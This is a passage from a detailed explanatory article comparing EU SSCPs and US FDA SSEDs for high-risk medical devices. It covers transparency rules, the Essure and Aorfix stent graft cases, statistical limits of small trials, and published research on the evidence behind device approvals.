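There seems to be no official count of the SSCPs now in Eudamed. The Commission's cost estimates imply that the current rules require roughly 7,250. MDCG expected that, when manufacturers could start uploading, a significant number of registered devices would still have no certificate or SSCP in the database. Any count made before mid-2027 would therefore be a poor measure of how many companies are ignoring the rules.

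### What stays closed in Europe

The MDR keeps the data that a company submits for CE marking confidential, and the SSCP is the main exception. The law also provides for the public to see a few other documents:

| Document | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Clinical evaluation report | The notified body and regulators, but not the public |
| Notified body's assessment report | Regulators, for devices that go through the expert panel procedure |
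| Periodic safety update report, with the notified body's evaluation | The notified body and regulators |
| Certificates, including refusals, withdrawals and restrictions | The public, through Eudamed |
| Clinical investigation reports | The public, with exceptions for confidential information |

EU rules are more open than US rules about refusals. The notified body must enter refused certificates in Eudamed, where the public can see them, while the FDA's template provides for an SSED only on approval. But a manufacturer that expects a refusal can withdraw its application first. The notified body must then inform the other notified bodies, and there is no similar duty to inform the public.

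The most important confidential document is the clinical evaluation report, because it contains the full assessment that the SSCP summarises. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the company left out an unfavourable study or described one too positively. BioMed Alliance argues that there is no clear legal, ethical or regulatory reason to keep these reports confidential. It says that patients took risks in the studies to advance medical knowledge, and that developers of new devices could learn from the reports what evidence was enough for similar devices. It also rejects the claim that the reports contain intellectual property.

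BioMed Alliance is right about patients, but it does not address the concern that shaped the American law, which was that competitors could use published data to avoid paying for their own trials. The EU could restrict that use for several years, as the United States does. Doctors could then read clinical evaluation reports immediately, while competitors would have to wait before relying on them.

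**Clinical investigation reports** should already be filling some of the gap. The sponsor of a study, usually the manufacturer, must submit a report within a year of the study's end, whatever the result, with a summary that the device's intended users can understand. If the sponsor stops the study early, it must submit the report within three months, and the report should become public immediately. Otherwise, the report should be public by the time the manufacturer registers the device and before it goes on sale. If the manufacturer has not registered the device within a year of submission of the report, the report should become public anyway, which means the public can also see reports on devices that failed and never reached the market.

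The Eudamed module for these reports held up the other modules, so the EU has been using a public folder on CircaBC, the Commission's file-sharing site. According to BioMed Alliance, the folder contained four reports by June 2026, compared with more than 1,300 applications a year to run clinical investigations.

Those two numbers do not give a publication rate, because many of the studies will still be running, some reports are not yet due for release, and not every application leads to a study. Even so, such delays do not plausibly explain a total of only four reports in five years. BioMed Alliance blames poor implementation of the rules, but does not establish whether sponsors failed to submit their reports or authorities failed to publish them. The fix depends on which it was, since a working database would help authorities publish reports but do little to make sponsors submit them.

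### How an SSCP changes over time

A manufacturer must keep its SSCP up to date for as long as the document is in use. The usual cycle is:

1. The manufacturer collects new data from follow-up studies, complaints, registries and published research.
2. It analyses them in a periodic safety update report, at least once a year for most implants and class III devices and at least every two years for class IIa implants.
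3. If the new data make anything in the SSCP incorrect or incomplete, it revises the summary and sends it to the notified body with the report.
4. The notified body evaluates the report and validates the revised summary against it.
5. The new version replaces the old one in Eudamed, and translations follow.

At step 3, the company does not have to send in purely editorial changes. As part of its regular surveillance, the notified body must also check that the company has updated the summary properly, which gives it a chance to catch missed updates. When a certificate for a class III device or most class IIb implants comes up for renewal, the company should submit a draft updated within the previous 12 months, even if there are no new data.

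Updates can be slow. Suppose the knee implant company finds the 4.0% rate on 1 February 2027, just after sending in its annual report. If it waits for the next report, the notified body receives the revised summary at the end of January 2028. Validation has no fixed time limit, but if it takes two months, the new master should be online by mid-April and the Portuguese translation by the end of July, almost 18 months after the company found the higher rate.

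The company could revise the summary sooner, and should do so for a serious problem. It must also report serious incidents and corrective actions to national authorities through a separate system, without waiting for the annual report. The SSCP is therefore better suited to showing how a device has performed over several years than to warning doctors about a sudden danger.

The SSED has no such cycle. The FDA's regulations describe it as a summary of the information that "was the basis for the order" approving the device, so later data fall outside its purpose. This makes it less useful for choosing an implant today but more useful for judging the original decision, because it shows what the FDA considered sufficient at the time.

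That may be harder with an SSCP. Its reference number always stays the same, each version gets a new revision number, and the revision history lists the date and main changes. But the guide doesn't require earlier versions to stay public. From an entry such as "updated complication rates", a reader would learn that the figures had changed but not what they had been. Keeping every version online would solve this at almost no cost, since they are ordinary PDF files.

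### Essure after its 2002 summary

Essure was a permanent contraceptive made of two small metal coils. A doctor placed one in each fallopian tube, and scar tissue grew around it and blocked the tube. The FDA approved the device in November 2002. The SSED described two studies without control groups, in which doctors had attempted the procedure on roughly 750 women. None of the women relying on the coils had become pregnant. Follow-up lasted about a year for most women in the main study and about two years in the smaller, earlier one, although the coils were meant to stay in place for life.

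Studies of that size can easily miss a rare complication. If a harm affects one woman in 1,000, there is a 47% chance that none of 750 women will experience it. Studies with short follow-up also miss harms that take five years to develop.

Thousands of women later reported problems, including persistent pain, suspected allergic reactions, and coils that had pierced an organ or moved into the abdomen. The FDA held a public meeting of outside experts in 2015. In 2016 it ordered Bayer, by then the manufacturer, to run a new study and required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, on the label. It restricted sales in April 2018, and Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of that year.

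These reports cannot show how common the problems were or how many of them the device had caused. Some of the risks were also already known, since the original studies had recorded some perforations. But a woman considering Essure in 2017 needed to know about the warning and the new study, and the 2002 SSED included neither. She would have had to look at the current label, the FDA's web pages on Essure and the FDA's database of adverse event reports.

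Under the European rules, the manufacturer of a device like Essure would have to add new follow-up results and corrective actions to its summary. That would put much of the later evidence in one place, but the manufacturer would also interpret the complaints. If it concluded that they revealed no new risk, it might leave the summary unchanged, and it would be up to the notified body to object when it reviewed the annual safety report. The public could not check that judgment because the safety report is confidential.

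## Reading both summaries of one device

The Aorfix stent graft has both an SSED and an SSCP, and the main evidence in both comes from the same trial. The device is a fabric tube with rings of springy metal wire. A surgeon threads it up from the groin to line an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst and kill. Blood flows through the tube, which takes the pressure off the bulge. The top of the tube must grip the *neck*, the stretch of aorta between the kidney arteries and the bulge. The neck bends sharply in some patients, and the manufacturer, Lombard Medical, designed Aorfix with them in mind.

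The FDA approved Aorfix on 14 February 2013 under PMA number P110032, without consulting an advisory panel. Innolitics' *AORFIX FLEXIBLE STENT GRAFT SYSTEM* reproduces the SSED. The European document is Lombard Medical's 41-page *Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance Aorfix* (2022). Some of the American figures on harms below come from Lombard Medical's *Understanding Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms*, a patient guide that the FDA published with the device's instructions.

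In the SSCP's revision history, Lombard Medical ticked "No" for validation by its notified body. The comparison is therefore a poor test of the European system, because it sets a finished government document against a company's first version. A validated SSCP for the same device might be much better. Comparing summaries of one device can't show which system is better, but it can show what a reader gets from each document and where to look for problems.

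### The approved use

The FDA approved Aorfix for necks that bend by up to 90 degrees. The European limit is 65 degrees, or 90 if open surgery would be too risky for the patient. Only the European use includes aneurysms that affect just the iliac arteries, the two branches that carry blood towards the legs.

In the SSED, the FDA explains why it did not allow that last use. Only three patients in the trial had an aneurysm in the iliac arteries alone, too few to show that the device was safe and effective for that use. In the SSCP, Lombard Medical lists these aneurysms among those the trial evaluated, but doesn't give the number of patients or any separate results. A surgeon who read only the SSCP could easily assume that the evidence was much stronger than it was.

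The *Implant Information* page on Lombard Medical's website advises against using the company's stent grafts in people under 60, because studies found that patients of that age did equally well with open surgery. The page refers readers to the SSCP for full details of risks and warnings, but the SSCP doesn't contain this advice. Its only age limit is a note that nobody has evaluated the device in people under 21. The company may have added the advice after 2022, in which case the SSCP needs an update.

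A reader also has to work out which version of the device the trial tested. The SSCP lists four generations with their dates but hardly describes how they differ. The current generation dates from June 2016 and has a new delivery system, the tube that carries the folded graft into the body. Patients in the trial and its extension had all received their grafts by February 2013, so they must have had an older delivery system. The new one is slimmer and may cause fewer injuries during insertion, but neither summary includes a trial of it.

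### The trial and its comparison group

The trial, called PYTHAGORAS, took place at 41 hospitals in the United States, three in Canada and one in Poland. Between 2006 and 2011, surgeons treated 218 patients with Aorfix. Another 76 had open surgery, in which the surgeon cuts into the abdomen and sews in a replacement tube.

The trial was not randomised, so the two groups differed from the start. According to Innolitics' copy of the SSED, the Aorfix patients were older, averaging 76 against 69, and their aortic necks bent more sharply, at 71 degrees against 48. The open-surgery patients had shorter and wider necks, which are harder to seal with a stent graft. A surgeon can use these figures to judge how fair the comparison is.

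The SSED also discloses that the trial did not go to plan. The main analysis was supposed to cover patients with necks angled between 60 and 90 degrees, and the planners considered 120 enough. But the hospitals and the central laboratory measured the angles differently, and the trial ended up with 109 patients in that range, 67 below it, and 42 above 90 degrees who should not have been included. After consulting the FDA, the company analysed patients in new groups, above and below 60 degrees. Choosing groups after a trial has started makes it easier to find a flattering result, so it matters that the SSED labels these groups *post hoc* and gives the original plan.

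The SSCP has none of this. Lombard Medical calls the trial "controlled" but doesn't mention the 76 patients who had open surgery. The company also doesn't state the trial's main outcome measures or report that 42 necks exceeded the limit. The SSCP covers 230 patients because it includes 12 whom surgeons treated while the FDA was still reviewing the application.

It also combines the results for all angles, although the European approval depends on whether the neck bends by more than 65 degrees. A surgeon could look for separate results in a journal article, *Five-year outcomes of the PYTHAGORAS U.S. clinical trial of the Aorfix endograft*, which covers patients with necks that bend by 60 degrees or more.

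The missing comparison would have made the device look better. Within 30 days, 24.3% of the Aorfix patients had a major complication, compared with 40.8% of those who had open surgery. The company therefore seems more likely to have left the comparison out through carelessness than to hide bad news. Information missing from a company's summary is not necessarily unfavourable.

### Missing patients and missing scans

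The SSED is most useful for its detail on follow-up. By July 2012, seven of the 210 patients who received the graft had been lost to follow-up and ten had withdrawn. Of the 196 due for a one-year check, 171 saw a doctor and 168 had a CT scan, but only 124 of the 196 (63%) had images good enough for every measurement the trial needed.

The company filled some of the gaps with later scans. It also ran a *tipping-point analysis*, which calculates how poor the missing patients' results would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The "one-year" check could take place from month 10 to month 22, so some results describe patients closer to two years after their operation.

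The FDA's text has mistakes too. In one paragraph, all 76 patients who had open surgery attended a 30-day visit, but the table lists 69 of 75.

The SSCP doesn't give the number of patients lost to follow-up, so a reader can only estimate how much is missing. The company counted 69 deaths from any cause within five years, which leaves at most 161 of the 230 patients alive. In the fifth year, it had usable images of 86 patients, about 53% of the survivors, to check for *endoleaks* (leaks of blood into the bulge around or through the graft). Some of the others probably saw a doctor without having a usable scan, as happened in the first year, but the SSCP doesn't explain the gap.

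Another problem is that the five-year percentages probably understate the true risks somewhat. The SSCP divides the five-year complications by all 230 patients, as if the company had followed every one of them for five years. But some patients died or left early, and none of the 12 extra patients could have reached five years. They joined from April 2012 onwards, and the company's data end on 3 January 2017, almost six years before the date on the document.

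### The numbers side by side

An asterisk marks figures from the American patient guide.

| | United States, 2013 | SSCP, 2022 | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum neck angle | 90° | 65°, or 90° if open surgery is too risky | Separate approvals |
| Aneurysms in the iliac arteries alone | Not approved | Included | Separate approvals |
| Aorfix patients in the trial | 218 | 230 | 12 patients treated later |
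| Comparison group | 76 | Not mentioned | Omission |
| Data up to | July 2012 | January 2017 | Later data |
| Lost to follow-up or withdrawn | 7 lost, 10 withdrawn | Not given | Omission |
| Any major complication within 30 days | 24.3%, against 40.8% with open surgery* | Only separate rates for each type | Omission |
| Free of the main device failures at one year | 90.7% | No combined figure | Omission |
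| Serious bleeding within 30 days | 12.4%* | 12.6% | 12 patients treated later |
| Heart attack within 30 days | 2.3%* | 1.7% | Unexplained |
| Death within 30 days | 1.8%* | 1.7% | 12 patients treated later |
| Aneurysm still growing | 1.2% at one year* | 1% at one year, 15% at five | Later data |
| Further procedures | 16.2% had a second procedure for any reason* | 13.9% needed the device replaced or revised within five years | Another definition |

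The heart attack counts in the two summaries are inconsistent. The American rate works out to five patients out of 218, and the European one is four out of 230, although the larger group should include everyone in the smaller one. The committee that reviewed complications may have reclassified a case, but the SSCP doesn't mention this.

The American figure for further procedures, 16.2%, counts any second procedure, while the European figure, 13.9%, counts only those that replaced or revised the device. The lower European figure therefore doesn't show that the device improved over time, even though it covers a longer period.

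The strongest reason to read the SSCP is its later data, which show two trends that are missing from the SSED. Almost no aneurysms were growing at one year, but 16 of the 108 that the company could measure were growing at five years. The share of patients with a broken barb, presumably one of the small hooks that anchor the graft, rose from 5% at one year to 23% at five.

The laboratory tests had not predicted the broken barbs. The FDA reports that grafts went through 400 million simulated heartbeats, some at a 90-degree bend, without damage that would compromise their function. Lombard Medical's product page, *Aorfix™*, equates 380 million heartbeats with ten years. In two patients, hardened plaque in the artery also wore through the fabric, which is hard to reproduce on a test rig.

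Still, the laboratory section of the Aorfix SSED is more informative than Symplicity Spyral's, which gives only "Pass" for a key joint. The FDA gives both the force needed to dislodge the main part of the Aorfix graft, 16.5 to 22.7 newtons, and the force expected in the body, 8.8 newtons. The SSCP has no laboratory results, and the European guide doesn't call for them.

In November 2013, soon after the American approval, the FDA let the company add warnings and precautions to the instructions based on continuing data, according to beudamed's database entry *P110032 S006*. This was a special supplement, so it did not lead to a new SSED. The SSCP warns about hardened plaque, and about necks that widen by 5 mm or more along their length, where the graft is more likely to slip. The instructions from December 2012 contain neither warning, so these may be the ones the FDA approved in 2013. The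 SSCP puts them in the same document as the trial results.

### What zero events can prove

In its American patient guide, Lombard Medical reports that none of the patients with straighter aortas developed respiratory failure, kidney failure, a serious infection or reduced blood flow to the bowel in the first 30 days. These are presumably the 67 patients whose aortic necks bent by less than 60 degrees. A patient could conclude that the risk of these complications is close to zero.

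The upper 95% limit shows how high the risk of a complication could still be when none of *n* patients has had it. If each patient has a risk *p*, the chance that one patient avoids the complication is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5%. Any higher risk would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

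(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and the limit is about 3/*n*.

For 67 patients, the limit is 3/67, so zero cases of breathing failure are compatible with a true risk of up to about 4.5%. In the trial as a whole, 1.4% of patients had breathing failure. If patients with straighter aortas had the same risk, there would be a roughly 40% chance that none of the 67 would have it. The guide's statement is accurate, but it is weak evidence that a straighter aorta protects against these complications.

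The rule is less accurate for very small samples. The FDA describes a durability test of eight grafts at a 90-degree bend, none of which failed. The rule gives a limit of 37.5%, while solving the equation exactly gives 31%, so the test could not rule out a problem that affects a quarter of grafts. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use and that nobody missed an event. If ten of the 67 patients had dropped out before being checked, *n* would be 57 and the limit would rise to 5.3%.

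### What remains unknown

Neither summary establishes how Aorfix performs beyond five years, although the graft is meant to last for life. The SSCP includes a study of 127 patients at a hospital in Norwich, England, with a survival graph that runs to ten years. The graph doesn't show how many patients were still being followed at each point, so the results for the last few years could be based on very few patients.

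The company describes its plan for filling the gaps in one sentence, saying it intends to collect more data from the Japanese national registry. It doesn't specify how many patients it expects, when it will report or what it wants to find out. The obvious questions are whether the broken barbs eventually let the graft slip and whether the current delivery system has changed the rate of complications. The European guide recommends describing such questions, but the SSCP doesn't list any.

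The SSCP is also out of date on the choice between a stent graft and open surgery. It says that patient preference is the strongest factor "until results from randomized controlled trials are available". But it doesn't report the studies comparing the two treatments that the company cites on its own website, or the group in PYTHAGORAS that received open surgery.

### Signs of a weak summary

Most of the warning signs in the Aorfix SSCP are visible without specialist knowledge:

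- Two tables disagree about the same event. One shows five burst aneurysms over five years, and the other shows four.
- Labels are wrong or notes are missing. The first column of the table of deaths is headed "30 Months" but comes before the one for 12 months, so it must mean 30 days. Several figures on endoleaks carry note marks with no notes to explain them.
- A percentage doesn't match the number of patients. In the Norwich study, eight patients had growing aneurysms at one year, which the company gives as 7.1%. Eight is 7.1% of 113, not of 127, so 14 patients were probably missing from the calculation.
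- The list of risks has no rates. It runs from urinary infections to death without indicating which are common, although the trial tables later in the document contain many of the rates.
- An answer is ambiguous. Under corrective actions, such as recalls, the company wrote "N/A" in the part for professionals and nothing in the part for patients. That could mean there were none, or that nobody filled in the section.
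- A judgment has no explanation. The SSCP lists seven deaths among 42 patients in an American registry and classes all of them as unrelated to the disease or the treatment. Two of these patients died 38 and 46 days after further procedures to deal with leaks. The classification may be right, but the SSCP doesn't give the causes of death or name who decided.
- The conclusion is stronger than the data. The company calls the registry results consistent with the trial. Two years after treatment, five of the ten aneurysms measured in the registry had grown by more than 5 mm, while 7% were growing in the trial. Doctors may have scanned mainly the patients with problems, which would make the registry look worse than it should, but the SSCP doesn't discuss this.
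- The text comes from another document. One warning refers readers to "Section 11", which exists in the instructions for use but not in the SSCP. The SSCP also describes the trial's follow-up as continuing, more than four years after the last patient should have finished.
- Advertising goes further than the summary. Lombard Medical's *Aorfix Brochure* claims that widening of the lower neck did not increase the risk of the graft slipping. The SSCP contains no result that would let a doctor check this.

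The part for patients is another weakness. It takes up 20 of the 41 pages and repeats most of the professional part, including the statistical tables and the instructions for surgeons. The same company had shown ten years earlier that it could write for patients, when it told Americans that "fewer than 13 out of 100 people" had significant blood loss.

The unexplained deaths and the claim of consistency are more serious faults than the wrong column heading because they affect how safe the device appears. The wrong heading is harmless if the reader notices it, though it is a reason to check the figures nearby. A notified body comparing the draft with the file should catch the conflicting totals and the missing notes, and could ask the company to justify its conclusions.

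### What neither document lets a reader check

Without results for each patient, a reader can't find the missing heart attack or test whether patients without usable scans did worse than the others. The reader also can't tell from the summaries whether the company ran another study and left it out.

According to both documents, an independent laboratory assessed the scans and a separate committee reviewed the complications. That makes the trial results more credible than if the company had done this alone. But readers still have to trust decisions they can't see, such as whether a faint shadow on a scan was a leak. The journal article may help fill some of the SSCP's gaps, but the trial's own investigators wrote it, so it is not an independent check on the data.

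## What researchers found when they studied the summaries

A reader can use a single SSED to look for weaknesses in one trial, and researchers can compare a hundred to work out what evidence the FDA usually accepts. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) found 139 studies of how regulators approve devices, how hospitals choose them and how they perform after sale. Of these, 97 concerned the FDA and only 16 the EU. Damkjær and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the lack of public data in Europe.

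### Few randomised trials

Dhruva, Bero and Redberg (2009) read the SSEDs for 78 high-risk cardiovascular devices that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2007. Their paper, *Strength of study evidence examined by the FDA in premarket approval*, is the best-known study of this kind. They wrote that nobody had systematically examined the evidence behind device approvals before.

The 78 SSEDs described 123 studies. Only 33 (27%) assigned patients to treatments at random, and 17 (14%) were blinded, meaning that patients or doctors did not know who had received which treatment. For 51 of the devices, approval was based on a single study. About a third of the approvals were supported by at least one randomised trial, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The average study enrolled 308 patients and the smallest enrolled 23, according to the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation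 Perform in the United States*.

Dhruva and colleagues also found that 187 of the studies' 213 main outcome measures (88%) were *surrogates*, which stand in for the outcomes patients care about most. A stent trial might count how often doctors had to reopen the same stretch of artery, instead of how many patients died or had heart attacks. Only 111 of the measures were compared with a control group, and 34 of those comparisons used retrospective control data.

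Some enrolled patients were also missing from the analysis. The numbers enrolled and analysed differed for 122 of the 157 outcome measures that Dhruva and colleagues could presumably check. Part of the difference may come from training patients, whom doctors treat while learning to use a device. Twenty of the 123 studies enrolled such patients and then excluded them. Excluding them can be reasonable, but the published results may then be better than a patient can expect from a surgeon using the device for the first time.

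The researchers acknowledged that they had only the SSEDs, which may have left out some information about the trials. But they argued that an SSED "should be a thorough and accurate compilation" of the FDA's critique, according to Science 2.0's *FDA Approving Medical Devices Without Sound Evidence*. A summary that fails to mention that a trial was randomised is flawed even if the trial was sound.

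### Old results and fixed targets as controls

A *concurrent control group* consists of patients who receive a different treatment, or none, during the same trial. Companies often run trials without one, since a fair comparison may require a sham operation, which is hard to design and to justify to the patients who get it. The FDA's guidance allows other kinds of control in some circumstances, such as when a disease has a high and predictable death rate.

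In *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices*, Mooghali, Dhruva and colleagues (2025) examined the 161 high-risk devices that received original FDA approval from 2019 to 2023. They excluded diagnostic devices, four devices with no public SSED and 13 with no *pivotal study* (the main study meant to establish safety and effectiveness). For 52 of the remaining 88, at least one main analysis compared the device with something other than a concurrent control group.

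Mooghali and colleagues give the share as 51%, which seems to be 52 of the 101 devices with an SSED. Among devices with a pivotal study, the share is 59%, which is the more useful figure. Three-quarters of the 52 devices were implants.

The 52 approvals involved 79 such analyses, of three types:

| Type of control | What the company compares its results with | Analyses | SSED explains why there was no concurrent group | SSED compares the two sets of patients |
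|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical control | Data on patients in earlier studies | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Objective performance criterion | A target number worked out from earlier trials or registries | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Performance goal | A target number with less robust data behind it | 63 | 1 | 3 |

Historical controls are weak because the two groups of patients differ in more than the device. The earlier patients may have been sicker, and their doctors may have had worse drugs or less practice. In the SSEDs that used historical controls, the comparison data were typically 11 years old by approval. If care improved in that time, a new device could look better than the old treatment without being better.

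Fixed targets have the same problem, although their reliance on earlier patients is less obvious. Suppose a company has to show that more than 85% of patients avoid serious complications for a year, a target based on old studies. In its trial, 182 of 200 patients (91%) do so. The lower 95% confidence limit is about 86%, so the device passes. But if 95% of patients who receive an existing device now avoid serious complications, the new device has almost twice the complication rate (9% against 5%), and the trial would not show this. A concurrent control group of 200 patients with the existing device would have had about 10 complications, compared with 18 in the group with the new device. That difference could still be due to chance, but readers would know about it.

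The FDA ranks trials with performance criteria or goals last among study designs, below trials with historical controls. *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices* (Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the ranking. The FDA also advises against concurrent controls without randomisation, the design used in the Aorfix trial, because they take as much work as a randomised trial and introduce more bias.

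Of the 79 analyses, 78 met their targets. A high success rate is to be expected because the FDA publishes SSEDs only for devices it approves. Only one SSED justified its performance goal, and the reason it gave was worrying. The device had missed its main target against a concurrent comparison group, so the performance goal, a fixed number, served as a second test.

The origin of the targets is often unclear. The FDA had established four of the seven objective performance criteria beforehand, but none of the performance goals. For 11 of the 63 goals, the SSED did not explain where the number came from. Only 11 of the 52 approvals had a control of this type written into the trial's public registration in advance. Some of the other companies may have agreed on the target with the FDA privately, but a reader cannot rule out that someone chose it after seeing the data.

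Mooghali and colleagues also point to the VICI venous stent, which the FDA approved on the basis of performance goals. Almost three years later, more than 30,000 of the stents were recalled because some had moved after implantation. This example is a weak argument because a control group might not have revealed the problem, and so many devices reach the market without a concurrent control that some are bound to be recalled. The stronger finding is that SSEDs seldom include the FDA's reasons for accepting the weaker comparison. One investigator extracted most of the data and a second checked a random fifth, so individual counts could be slightly off.

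### SSEDs against journal articles

Doctors usually learn about trials from journals. In *Selective reporting in trials of high risk cardiovascular devices*, Chang, Dhruva and colleagues (2015) checked how much doctors would miss by relying on them. They searched for a journal article matching each of the 177 studies in the FDA's documents for 106 cardiovascular devices approved from 2000 to 2010.

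Researchers found articles on 86 of the 177 studies (49%). The other 91 had not been published by 1 January 2013, though some may have come out later. The 86 articles covered 60 devices. For the other 46 devices, a doctor relying on journals would have found none of the studies the FDA had considered.

The articles that did appear were published an average of 6.5 months after approval, and the longest delay was seven and a half years. TCTMD's *Data Submitted to FDA in Support of Cardiovascular Devices Often Differ*, a report from a cardiology news site, adds that a third of the pivotal studies with an article were in print before approval, while for the rest the SSED came first.

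Chang and colleagues then compared the two accounts of each published study. The number of enrolled patients differed in 22 of the 86. The average discrepancy was about 13 patients, but the largest was 181. For the 152 main outcome measures in the FDA's documents, the results compared as follows:

| Result in the article | Measures |
|---|---|
| Identical | 69 (45%) |
| Similar | 35 (23%) |
| Substantially different | 17 (11%) |
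| Impossible to compare | 31 (20%) |

Fifteen of the measures did not appear in the articles, and three had become secondary outcomes. The articles did not identify another 43 as either primary or secondary. A company that wanted to play down a disappointing result could do any of these things, but so could a researcher who wrote the article carelessly or had later data.

The comparison also doesn't establish which account was right. The FDA's wasn't always the more cautious one. TCTMD reports that Medtronic's Talent stent for the chest aorta looked better in the SSED than in the article, by enough to change the interpretation of the result. Readers who have both documents can spot such a conflict and ask about it, which they couldn't do with the journal article alone.

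The gap has narrowed since then. A 2007 law made companies register trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register, and post the results there. Swanson, Johnston and Ross (2021), in *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*, examined 165 pivotal trials of cardiovascular devices that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2020:

| | Trials completed before the law took effect | Trials completed afterwards |
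|---|---|---|
| Registered | 24 of 48 (50%) | 115 of 117 (98%) |
| Results on the register | 7 of 48 (15%) | 98 of 117 (84%) |
| Article in a journal | 28 of 48 (58%) | 100 of 117 (85%) |
| Results in at least one of the two | 29 of 48 (60%) | 114 of 117 (97%) |

The older trials had more time to reach a journal, so the true improvement in publication may be larger than it looks. Other pressures on companies could have contributed to the improvement. The articles were also more accurate than Chang's results suggest. In 120 of the 128 published trials, the article used the same main measure of effectiveness as the SSED and reported a result within 5% of it. Swanson and colleagues' test was easier to pass than Chang's, because they looked only at pivotal trials and accepted a match on any one main measure.

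Researchers found no sign that companies were keeping negative results from these trials out of journals. Journals published 8 of the 10 trials that FDA reviewers had judged negative, and 116 of the 150 they had judged positive. But the sample has only ten negative trials, and it excludes trials of devices that the FDA never approved.

The main result of a recent pivotal trial can now be found outside the SSED as well. The SSED is still useful for the smaller supporting studies, the laboratory tests, the panel's votes and the FDA's reasons, and for checking the journal article.

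### Company-written summaries on the 510(k) route

Most American devices never get an SSED. They reach the market through the *510(k)* route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The company usually needs no clinical data, and it writes the public summary itself as part of its application.

The eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* sets much looser rules than the FDA's template for an SSED. The company identifies the predicate, compares the two devices and describes the intended use. It can use a description of the device that "might be found in the labeling or promotional material". If the decision also relied on tests, the summary must include "a brief discussion" of them, any adverse effects and complications from the clinical tests, and the company's own conclusions.

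Even the basis for equivalence can be hard to find. Fraser and colleagues reported in 2018 that scientific evidence of equivalence was public for only 16% of a sample of 50 new implants and 3% of the 1,105 predicates listed for them. Damkjær and colleagues note that only 17.5% of a random sample of 1,000 devices from this route had any published research.

The largest recent study of these summaries covers devices that use AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents on 691 of these devices, released between 1995 and July 2023. They pooled 510(k) clearances (668), *De Novo* decisions for new low-to-moderate-risk devices with no predicate (20) and premarket approvals (3), so their totals almost entirely reflect the 510(k)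 route.

The documents omitted the study design for 323 devices (47%), the sample size for 368 (53%) and the participants' demographics for 660 (96%). They cited a randomised trial for six devices and reported patient outcomes, such as survival, for three. Only 42 mentioned any potential health risk.

The documents for 496 devices contained no safety assessment. These made up 73% of the 510(k) devices, 45% of the De Novo ones and one of the three with premarket approval. The numbers add up to the 496 devices without an assessment, although the article's wording suggests that these are the shares with one. Devices from 2021 onwards were more likely than earlier ones to have results for separate groups of patients (19% against 3%), but less likely to have a safety assessment (13% against 37%).

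These figures don't establish that companies write worse summaries than the FDA does. An AI tool that measures the size of an organ is less dangerous than a heart valve, and its maker often has no clinical trial to describe. Three premarket approvals are also too few for a comparison, and details missing from a summary may be in the confidential application. More plausibly, writers leave out what nobody requires. The FDA's template requires reviewers to compare a trial's patients with Americans who have the disease, while a 510(k) writer can often omit any description of the patients. FDA staff also leave out information, and rarely explained the choice of control group in the SSEDs that Mooghali and colleagues read.

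### European studies without European summaries

Researchers who wanted to do similar work in Europe had no summaries to read. An EU-funded project called CORE-MD, set up to advise regulators on clinical evidence for devices, therefore searched medical journals. Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues summarise its three main reviews, which covered 641 studies of 114 devices:

| Devices | Number | Share of studies that were randomised trials | Share of studies in print when the device was approved |
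|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 71 | 19% | 9% |
| Hip and knee implants | 30 | 9% | 0% |
| Diabetes systems | 13 | 29% | 18% |

*Quality and transparency of evidence for implantable cardiovascular medical devices* (Siontis, Coles and colleagues, 2023) screened almost 45,000 records and found no forward-looking clinical study for 21 of the 71 devices it covered. None of the 71 had a randomised trial published before its CE marking. Studies published before the marking had a median of 31 patients, compared with 135 for those published later.

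The results for joint implants were worse. *Clinical investigations to evaluate high-risk orthopaedic devices*, by Lübbeke, Combescure and colleagues, studied ten hip stems, ten hip cups and ten knee systems picked at random from lists of implants on the European market. For the 28 implants whose approval year could be found, every article came out at least three years after CE marking. Eight of the 30 implants had no article, though the search covered up to 20 years after approval. The median time from treating a study's first patient to publishing its results was 10 years.

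These reviews covered what was published in journals, which may differ greatly from what notified bodies saw. A company could have run a good trial and kept the results in its file. Some of the companies that applied to the Belgian public insurer had a randomised trial of their device, although it may have finished after CE marking. CORE-MD's findings are therefore good evidence that doctors had access to little research, but weaker evidence that manufacturers had done little.

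Almost all the devices also reached the market under the old directives. Little information is available on devices assessed under the MDR. Of the first nine implants submitted to the EU's expert panels, one had a randomised trial, with 43 patients, according to a German count cited by Hulstaert and colleagues.

### The missing audit of SSCPs

No published study seems to have compared a sample of SSCPs with the manufacturers' files, or even with journal articles, as Chang and colleagues did for SSEDs. This gap matters because validation is supposed to ensure that SSCPs are accurate.

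Comparing the summaries with the files is difficult because it requires each device's clinical evaluation report, which is confidential. Asking for the reports doesn't help much, and Damkjær and colleagues quote an email explaining that one notified body "sees the clinical data as being commercially sensitive". Some manufacturers might agree to share a file, but they would probably be the ones with the best summaries. For a fair audit, a regulator would need to choose the sample, or notified bodies would need to give researchers access under a duty of confidentiality.

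Comparing SSCPs with public sources is easier. For devices sold in both the US and the EU, researchers could check each SSCP against the SSED, as in the Aorfix example, or against published articles and trial registers. They would find miscopied rates and missing comparison groups, but they would often fail to find studies the company had left out, because the old directives did not require companies to register device trials. It is also early for such work, since Eudamed is unlikely to hold a large sample of SSCPs before the middle of 2027.

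### Exposure without improvement

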